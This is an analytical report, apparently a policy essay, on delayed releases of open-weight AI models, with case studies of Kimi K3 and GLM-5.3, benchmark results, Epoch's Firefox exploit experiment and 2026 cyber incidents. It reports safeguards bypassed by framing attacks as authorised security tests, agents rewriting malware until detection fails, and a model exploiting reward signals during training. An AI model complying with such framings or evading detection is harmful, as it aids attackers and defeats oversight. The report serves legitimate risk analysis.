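t = 30 × log₂(D/B)

The developer should wait 90 days if the daily damage would start at eight times the daily benefit, and publish at once if the two would be equal. With the slower rate of patching, the same ratio would mean waiting 681 days, far longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking. Nobody can measure *D* or *B* precisely, but a rough guess is enough to tell whether the wait should be weeks or years. The formula suits fixable flaws, not dangers such as an engineered virus, where a defence could take years.

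A rival can end the benefit of the closed stage at any time by publishing an equally capable model. Suppose this happens on day 45, which is about as long as GLM-5.2's lead over Kimi K3. At the faster rate, 35% of systems are still exposed that day, whatever delay the first developer had planned. If the first developer still waits until day 120, its users go another 75 days without the weights and hardly any system is safer. It should therefore bring its decision forward when a rival publishes.

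The possibility that a rival will publish is a weaker reason to hurry, because until the rival does, each day of waiting still spares the exposed systems a day of attacks. But that possibility reduces the total benefit the developer can expect from waiting, which may then be too small to justify an elaborate programme.

The time Glasswing gave defenders to prepare had a similar limit. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. On that evidence, defenders had about seven months to prepare after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

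### Deciding when the stage ends

| Rule | When the weights come out | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | On a date announced in advance | Defenders can plan | The date takes no account of what people discover meanwhile |
| Set conditions | When the evidence meets them | Slow repairs or bad test results extend the stage | The stage may never end, or the developer may relax the conditions |
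| Matching others | Once equally capable weights are public | The release adds little new risk | If everyone follows the rule, nobody publishes first |
| Opening old models | After a successor has replaced the model | The company loses few sales | The timing follows the product cycle, not the state of defences |

A fixed delay is the easiest kind of closed stage to announce and to check. Z.ai chose a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. But two weeks may be long enough for a model that adds little and far too short for one that can break into most servers, and the developer has to set the delay before it knows which kind of model it has.

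Conditions deal with that problem better, as long as the developer writes them down beforehand. A sensible combination would be a minimum period, a list of findings that would extend it, and a date by which the developer must either publish or explain publicly why it hasn't. The deadline protects users from a temporary closed stage that becomes permanent without explanation.

Thinking Machines followed the third rule with Inkling. The rule's weakness, shared by any decision based on marginal risk, is that some developer has to go first, and the first is likely to be the least cautious.

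Publishing the weights of superseded models seems a natural compromise, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly promised to do it. TechBriefly (2026) describes xAI publishing older models once newer ones are stable, starting with Grok 1 in 2024. In August 2025 the company published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its "best model last year" (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* points out that the licence limited commercial models built on it, so the release was less open than it sounded.

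Musk also promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, and in February 2026, when those six months were up, he confirmed that xAI would do it. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that the model was still available only through xAI's own interfaces a year after the promise. That source is weak, but the promise was clearly too vague. Musk gave an approximate date and no conditions, so nobody could tell whether xAI was late because of safety, sales or neglect.

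Meta published its newest models instead of waiting for successors. When it released Llama 4, its most advanced series, in 2025, it gave no public assessment of the models against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues, though the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. That year Meta also suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. So neither company offers a tested example of a closed stage that ends on schedule and for stated reasons.

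If xAI had published Grok 3's weights on time, the model would have been a year old. Given the usual lag between closed and open models, other developers would already have published weights of similar ability, so the release would probably have added little risk. It would also have been less useful to customers who wanted a strong model, though researchers could still have learned from it. The rule is less safe if the older model is unusually good at one dangerous task, because a successor can replace it commercially long before any open model is as good at that task.

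### When a closed stage isn't worth running

Many releases are only slightly more capable than earlier models, so gradual access does little to smooth the increase. It would also be unnecessary for a closed model whose developer had tested it thoroughly, left a margin for error, and built reliable monitoring and safeguards. In practice developers have not done all of this well, which makes a cautious start more useful. The case for one is even stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights, because publication cannot be reversed.

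It is still reasonable to doubt that small improvements in capability justify a full closed stage. If a new open-weight model would find few flaws that existing ones miss, a Glasswing-style programme would mostly produce duplicate reports for tired maintainers, and a short stage to catch unexpected behaviour would be enough. Mythos Preview was different because it was a jump in a specific ability and defenders could do something about it.

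### How closed stages go wrong

The most common weakness of a closed stage is that nobody says in advance what would stop the release. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that its partners' findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan for the full GPT-2. It didn't say which findings or how much misuse. Three months later it published the full model, despite its partners' less reassuring findings. That may well have been the right decision, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the plan. Seven years later, Thinking Machines hasn't settled what would stop a release either.

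The developer also usually judges its own results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they share unflattering results. That concern still applies. Such a board could also sign off on each step, though it would need enough technical staff to keep up with release schedules measured in weeks.

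A company that is losing customers to a rival's open model has a financial reason to cut the closed stage short, while one that earns well from its interface has a reason to prolong it and call the delay a safety measure. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, so even a programme for defenders can become a source of revenue. Conditions written in advance help against both temptations, because the company has to explain any departure from them.

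The weights can also leak during a closed stage. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing it, and the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same survey found that serious research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a leak on day 12 leaves almost no time for it. A leak is worse than an early release in one respect, because defenders may not know that their time to prepare is over. A developer shouldn't plan a closed stage longer than it can protect the weights, and it should tell defenders at once if the weights leak.

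Finally, people behave differently while a provider is watching. A criminal who knows that the weights will be public in a month has good reason to wait, so a month of monitored use with little misuse is weak evidence about what will happen after release. OpenAI did catch state-backed hackers using its interface, but they had no release of the weights to wait for. Honest users hold back too. A hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company, for example, won't try its most valuable uses until it can run the model itself. Monitored use therefore understates both the harm and the benefit of publishing the weights. Developers learn the most from it when they study what each blocked request was trying to achieve and have their own testers continue the attempt with the safeguards off.

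## Two delayed releases of 2026: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies offered strong models through an interface before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and Z.ai planned to wait about 14 with GLM-5.3. Only Z.ai described the wait as a safety measure.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American government institutes published a joint preliminary assessment, based on two tests, of how well the model could hack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

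One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, which is running code of the model's choice.

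The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

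These results are incomplete because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. The American models also ran without their filters, so a criminal with an ordinary account would have had trouble getting the same performance from them.

Forkast reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the licence was a custom one. The assessment had no visible effect on the release. It made no recommendation about publishing and named no level of ability that would have counted against publishing. It mainly compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, which made Kimi K3 look weak. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for a decision about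 publishing the weights, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking.

Still, the 11 days were useful because two governments tested the model and published their results before anyone could download it, although Moonshot hadn't presented the interval as a time for review.

### Z.ai's announcement

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. In a Reuters report that day by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models.

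Only the reason for the delay was new, since Moonshot had held back Kimi K3's weights for nearly as long. Concordia AI is also not a neutral observer, because it wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai that appeared three months later. Still, a public reason is useful, because a company that has once said a model is too dangerous to publish immediately will find it harder to release a more dangerous one without explanation.

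According to the announcement, quoted by the aggregator traeai, the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", so selected security partners would evaluate it first "in controlled settings". Z.ai had already tested the model with several organisations. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists eight, all Chinese: Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security firms and laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

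Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 before its weights were released. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), published four days after the announcement, describes a limited release to trusted partners. SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's documentation, says the model was available through the company's API, its ZCode programming tool and its coding subscription while the weights were still unavailable. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai may have widened access during the two weeks, or given partners a version with fewer restrictions. If ordinary subscribers had the model from the start, defenders' only advantage over them came from what the filters blocked.

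Z.ai described three protections: a system that screened risky requests, another that monitored the model's work, and training that taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai meant them to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised testing. It would also reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.

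Trained refusals are the only safeguard that would come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Two weeks from the announcement was 28 August, and Z.ai seems to have kept to its plan or come within a few days of it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that the weights had been public for more than a month, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

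According to Z.ai's model card, which accompanies the download, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5.2, so it needs the same hardware. The 320 billion figure is for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the MIT licence, apparently while it was still withholding GLM-5.3.

### What Z.ai claimed

Z.ai published its own test results with the announcement.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
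|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Confirm flaws in source code by triggering an error | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in V8 into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Complete attack-building tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen attribute the scores in the last column to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but the model card lists them under Fable 5, the public version. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking. Scores this high probably come from Mythos 5, because Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a weaker model.

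The CyberGym result made headlines because GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5. The lead is 0.7 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once on each task. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. CyberGym also tests a narrower skill than discovering new flaws. noze points out that when the benchmark's creators looked for unknown flaws, their agents produced 759 crashes, which people then had to check by hand. They confirmed nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities.

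On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are more relevant to attackers, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 but far ahead of its predecessor. In two hours it completed 105 ExploitGym tasks and Kimi K3 completed 36. Part of that lead came from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model writes, using 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. With six hours, the lead narrowed to 130 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 70 for Kimi K3. Speed would matter less to an attacker running a downloaded model overnight than it does in this test.

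Z.ai also reported 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, including operating systems and browser engines. According to SemiAnalysis, the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981. Sources disagree about their severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) and SemiAnalysis, which cites Z.ai's post, both say that 1,097 were of medium to high severity. Axios, citing Z.ai's disclosure site, says that more than 1,000 were "critical and high".

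The difference matters because a group that includes medium-severity flaws could contain few that an attacker would want. The wording taken from Z.ai's post is safer to use because it gives the number and the description together. Axios also attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all.

### Whether Z.ai trained the model to hack

Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's own account makes it sound as though the skill appeared by itself. The company titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and the model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased post-training.

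*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* largely reconciles the two. Z.ai deliberately added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model improved at this as intended. It also improved surprisingly much at turning flaws into attacks. The article adds that the model did so by pursuing rewards its training offered for exploiting vulnerabilities. Calling the gain "emergent" is therefore fair given its size, but misleading about its source.

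A company that trains a model to find bugs can't assume the model won't also become good at attacking. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, while its CyberGym score rose by only seven points. CyberGym had less room to rise, since GLM-5.2 already scored 77.2%. So a developer that trains for any security skill needs to test the more dangerous related skills before it sets a release date.

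### What outside testers found

Several outside assessments came out after the weights were released. The earliest, which CAISI published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI measured a somewhat higher score for the model on ExploitBench than Z.ai did.

Anthropic followed with a study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In 410 attempts to build a working attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Blanco. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of six. Fasano and colleagues, who carried out the study for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They concluded that these lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

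Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai for customers, and it presented GLM-5.3 as confirmation that it had been right to restrict Mythos Preview in April. The capability finding still holds up well, because Z.ai had the opposite reasons to exaggerate and arrived at nearly the same comparison. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July. The finding about safeguards has less outside support, although SaferAI's tests had shown a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2.

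The press sometimes overstated the finding. The headline *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) doesn't distinguish between Mythos Preview and the stronger Mythos 5. Z.ai itself placed Mythos 5 far ahead of GLM-5.3 at building attacks. GLM-5.3 also struggled with longer attacks, completing only three of the 13 that Irregular set it.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published the most instructive assessment on 30 October, and its account of what went wrong at first is more useful than the final score. On 2 October the institute had reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 was already out by then, and other testers had reported that it was much stronger, so the institute repeated the test (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*,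 2026).

The institute used the 41 ExploitBench tasks, with one attempt at each and a limit of 300 turns. The model had to submit its own code to a scoring tool, which ran it and scored the result from 0 to 16. In the first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, while its supposedly weaker predecessor had averaged 2.80.

According to the records, GLM-5.3 scored low because it never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it scored zero on them regardless of what it had written. The institute then changed three settings in the scaffold. Two ensured that the model could see its earlier reasoning as it worked, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose from 0.61 to 8.34.

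| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks that reached the top level | Tasks that reached at least the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The same weights scored almost 14 times as high after the institute changed three settings, without any further training. GLM-5.2's score rose much less, from 2.80 to 3.37. If Z.ai or a regulator had relied on the first run to decide whether to publish, they would have concluded that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The institute changed all three settings together, so it can't tell which mattered most.

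It is also hard to dismiss the final score as a fluke, because three testers with different set-ups got similar results for GLM-5.3.

| Tester | Attempts at each task | Score out of 16 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Three, combined | 8.70 | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | Three, best one counted | About 9.8 | About 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | One | 8.34 | 52.1% |

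Z.ai's figure was, if anything, a little low, because reaching half marks in a single attempt is harder than doing so with the best of three. The Japanese run was also cheap, costing an estimated $679 for all 41 tasks at Z.ai's prices, or under $17 each. It took about 74.5 hours of computing in total.

The institute cautioned that success in the test doesn't amount to taking over someone's computer, because it ran V8 without the other layers that protect Chrome users. The test also doesn't show that the model can discover new flaws. All the flaws were already known, and its training data may have included analyses, fixes or even finished attacks. The institute also warned that failure under one set of conditions, as in its own first run, doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because people who have the weights can change the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts.

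### What two weeks could achieve

The delay could have helped most directly by giving software owners time to repair the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai and its partners had found. If owners repaired half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would fix about 670 in two weeks. Anthropic's open-source reports suggest a slower rate, with half repaired every 227 days or so, at which owners would fix only about 100 in that time. Some owners had probably received reports before the announcement, which would raise both figures. Even so, most of the flaws were probably still unrepaired when the weights came out, and another user's copy of GLM-5.3 might find any flaw that the model had found before.

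The developers could also have used the time to build safeguards that still work after the weights are published. Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to strengthen its protections, but a month later Anthropic's researchers bypassed the model's trained refusals with simple techniques.

Z.ai could easily have published clear criteria for releasing GLM-5.3. It announced a two-week delay and listed what it would do, but it named no test result that would make it wait longer or cancel the release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model passed its security assessment or the two weeks simply ran out. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI later called for developers to suspend a release if a model crosses a threshold set in advance. If Z.ai had such a threshold for GLM-5.3, it didn't disclose it when it announced the delay.

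Outside review worked better for Kimi K3, even though it had no declared safety delay. AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before its weights came out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights, and other assessments came later still. Z.ai's partners may have done thorough work, but Z.ai chose them, and a private review gives defenders elsewhere little to act on. Z.ai could also have invited a government institute to test the model and publish the results before 28 August. Two weeks is short for such work, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows that a preliminary version can be done in one week.

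Defenders had 143 days between 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 28 August, when this level of attack-building ability became available without restriction. Z.ai's delay accounted for only the last two weeks of that time. In June, Anthropic had still expected rivals to need 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai took less than three.

A longer delay to GLM-5.3 would have been valuable mainly if somebody had also paid to repair the flaws. The next open-weight model that clearly matched it at hacking may have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November. If no other company had got there first, Z.ai could have kept this level of ability out of free circulation for at least 82 days instead of 14. In that time, about 85% of the flaws would have been fixed at the faster rate of repair, and about 22% at the slower rate. Z.ai couldn't have known how long its lead would last,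 but it could have extended the delay one month at a time while it was still ahead.

### Z.ai's case for wide access

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. Axios reports that the company argued on X that a world with openly exposed software also needs open defences. Z.ai announced an Open Source Shield programme to audit selected projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work, along with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. Wagner called the plan "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset.

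The complaint about closed access has merit. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program had little chance of being chosen. Price also matters to such volunteers. In the Japanese test, getting a first measurable result on a task cost an estimated $3.70 in computing with GLM-5.3 and $7.26 with Opus 4.8, even though GLM-5.3 used more tokens.

But most of what Z.ai promised maintainers doesn't depend on publishing the weights. OpenVuln, the audits and the extra functions in ZCode all run on a service that Z.ai controls, and it could have offered them to every open-source project while keeping the weights closed for another two months. The people who needed the weights were those who couldn't send their data to Z.ai, such as a company investigating a break-in. Hugging Face managed such an investigation in July with GLM-5.2, which anyone could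 still download while GLM-5.3 was closed. During a longer wait, these users would still have had a good model, though not the better one.

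## What happened after GLM-5.3 could be downloaded

From the end of August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Z.ai could no longer see what people did with it. Outsiders have had to judge the effects from indirect signs, mostly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI used the model to break into six versions of the Firefox browser. October was an alarming month for software makers. Attackers also ran several large automated operations, but investigators have not publicly traced any of them to GLM-5.3.

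### What people can see after a release

| Sign | What people can learn from it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How often people fetched the file from the original site | Who they are, copies passed on elsewhere, use through hosting companies |
| Altered copies | What changes people made and chose to share | Copies that people keep to themselves |
| Incident reports | The damage, and often how the attacker got in | Usually which model the attacker used, if any |
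| Vulnerability counts | How many flaws people found and catalogued | Flaws that owners fix quietly or attackers keep secret |

Vulnerability counts are the easiest of these to misread. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 came out in late October with 167 security patches. But Mozilla had by then started publishing a notice for each memory-safety flaw its own staff found, instead of grouping them under a single entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are an unreliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to catalogue flaws they discover themselves. A count can rise because software is getting worse, defenders are searching harder, or the counting method has changed.

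### Six versions of Firefox

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Firefox has one because Mozilla develops it in the open, so a fix appears in the public source code before the next version ships. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaw. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out the flaw from it and use it against everyone still running the old version. Attackers have been able to do this for decades, but it took skill and speed.

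*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone. The model identified which code changes concerned security and chose which flaws to use.

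The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours.

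The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Someone starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for a first attack, though later attacks would be cheap. Even the first would probably cost much less than Epoch spent, because Epoch had to reproduce the conditions on each release date.

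The published fixes alone were also not enough for GLM-5.3 to attack the most recent versions. It needed a second flaw that nobody had made public, and Cornelißen reports that it found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make such attacks considerably harder, but they don't know whether a similar attack would work against the new version.

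A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights five days later.

Neither Z.ai nor any company that hosted GLM-5.3 for the researchers stopped the experiment. The researchers had called the task a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. This weakens the hope that hosting companies will catch misuse that an open-weight developer can't see. It also means that a longer closed stage with the same monitoring would probably have missed this kind of use.

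The experiment shows what the model can do but does not measure how often criminals use it this way. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files. Epoch does not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### How Mozilla responded

Firefox and Chrome now get an update every week. The six versions that Epoch attacked were current for 40 days in total, or just under a week each. An attacker who started on the day a version came out and needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days to use the attack, and longer against people who put off updating. Mozilla can't shorten the cycle indefinitely, because a browser needs several days of testing before release.

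*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) describes other measures by Mozilla. Mozilla has gone back to keeping certain tests secret until the fix has shipped, because a test that checks whether a flaw has come back can reveal how the flaw works. It also plans to stagger its fixes, but hasn't said when it will start. An attacker normally needs at least two flaws to take over Firefox, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox around it. If Mozilla publishes fixes for these two layers at different times, each fix reveals only one of the flaws the attacker needs.

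Staggering wouldn't have stopped Epoch's latest attacks, in which the model found the missing flaw itself. It helps only if defenders with stronger models have already removed most of the flaws an open-weight model could find. Mozilla believes it has made progress on this. It has searched Firefox with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models since February and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

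But every published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. An open-weight model therefore doesn't need to be able to discover a flaw to exploit it, if it can understand the fix. If a programme such as Project Glasswing produces fixes faster than users receive them, it can briefly increase the danger from weaker models.

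Firefox users are comparatively well protected because the browser updates itself. Epoch's researchers worry more about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Keeping source code private offers some protection, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from fixes for Windows, whose code is not public. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

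### Black October

On 21 and 22 October, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that people began to call the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes the argument that followed over whether AI was to blame. The label covers both flaws that researchers reported and attacks by criminals or states, and AI played different parts in them.

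The most serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find a critical flaw, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did.

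The PHP Foundation says one of the flaws had come up in a security audit in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server and couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't break existing software, so work kept stalling. Calif's report on 11 August showed how serious the problem was, but the fix still took 71 days. OpenAI and the firm Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits, which suggests that an attacker with comparable tools could have found them too, although there is no public evidence that one did.

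That process ended with a small-scale patch gap. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and people kept circulating it after the firm deleted it. According to the foundation, the security company Chainguard then released software containing the fix before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, because they run versions of PHP that are no longer supported.

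GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage code, had two flaws of the highest severity that are easy to confuse. One had been in the software for 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Attackers used the other against Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project (Arghire, *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, 2026).

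*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists several more incidents from the same week, including a set of Linux flaws that someone posted in the wrong group chat. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) adds the attack on the software company ConnectWise, which Microsoft attributes to a group aligned with China. Le Fil IA is a weak source because AI agents write its summaries and no person reads them before publication.

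| Incident | What happened | Model shown to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Researchers reported two critical flaws | Closed: GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of them |
| GitLab | Two flaws of the highest severity, one used against Alpine Linux | Not established |
| ConnectWise | Attackers tried to log in to over 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems | Not established; the attackers used ARTEX, an open agent framework |
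| eMudhra | The certificate company had used trivially weak keys, one of them the number 4 | Closed: a researcher says Claude broke them in one request |
| LiteLLM | Someone published a version containing a password stealer | Not established |
| Zeabur | Attackers compromised 321,810 accounts at the hosting company | Not established |

Attackers in the cases marked "Not established" may still have used AI. But the month's cases provide little evidence about open-weight models in particular. In both cases where the model was identified, a researcher was using a closed model to find a weakness. The ConnectWise attackers used an open agent framework, but such frameworks can usually run on open or closed models.

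### The attack on Taiwan's government

The best-documented automated attack of the summer took place in July, before Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. The Israeli security firm Dream made it public in August. Over about four days, a system of up to eight agents launched 12 waves of attacks on Taiwanese government networks, according to SecurityBrief Asia. TechRadar reports that it broke into 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

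Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said it had first detected the activity in July through its own monitoring (SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026)). The claim that the attack was "fully autonomous" is more doubtful. According to CyberScoop, Dream itself wrote that a system this effective takes "more work than 'just' running a model" and needs careful adjustment. The agents could change tactics when blocked, but people with considerable skill had prepared them.

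No one has publicly shown which model carried out the attack. The attackers combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got past a model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test, which can work on both open and closed models. SecurityBrief Asia mentions "public AI models", which could mean either kind. TechRadar writes that the attackers used "eight open-source AI models", apparently mistaking Dream's eight agents for eight models. A reader of that article would count the attack as evidence about open weights, but the published findings don't support that.

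It is just as uncertain who was responsible. Taipei Times (2026) reported a suspected link to China. Dream's analysis of the language suggested that the operator spoke Chinese but did not identify a state or a known group, and the ministry did not name a country.

Investigators would learn even less from most attacks. A victim's records contain the commands an attacker ran, and two different models can produce the same commands. Dream learned as much as it did because it found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation. Without such a mistake by the attacker, investigators need either a seized computer with the weights on it or the records of a company that ran the model.

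### What a closed provider can see

Anthropic had such records for the attackers who used Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The main work left to the spies was refining the agents' instructions.

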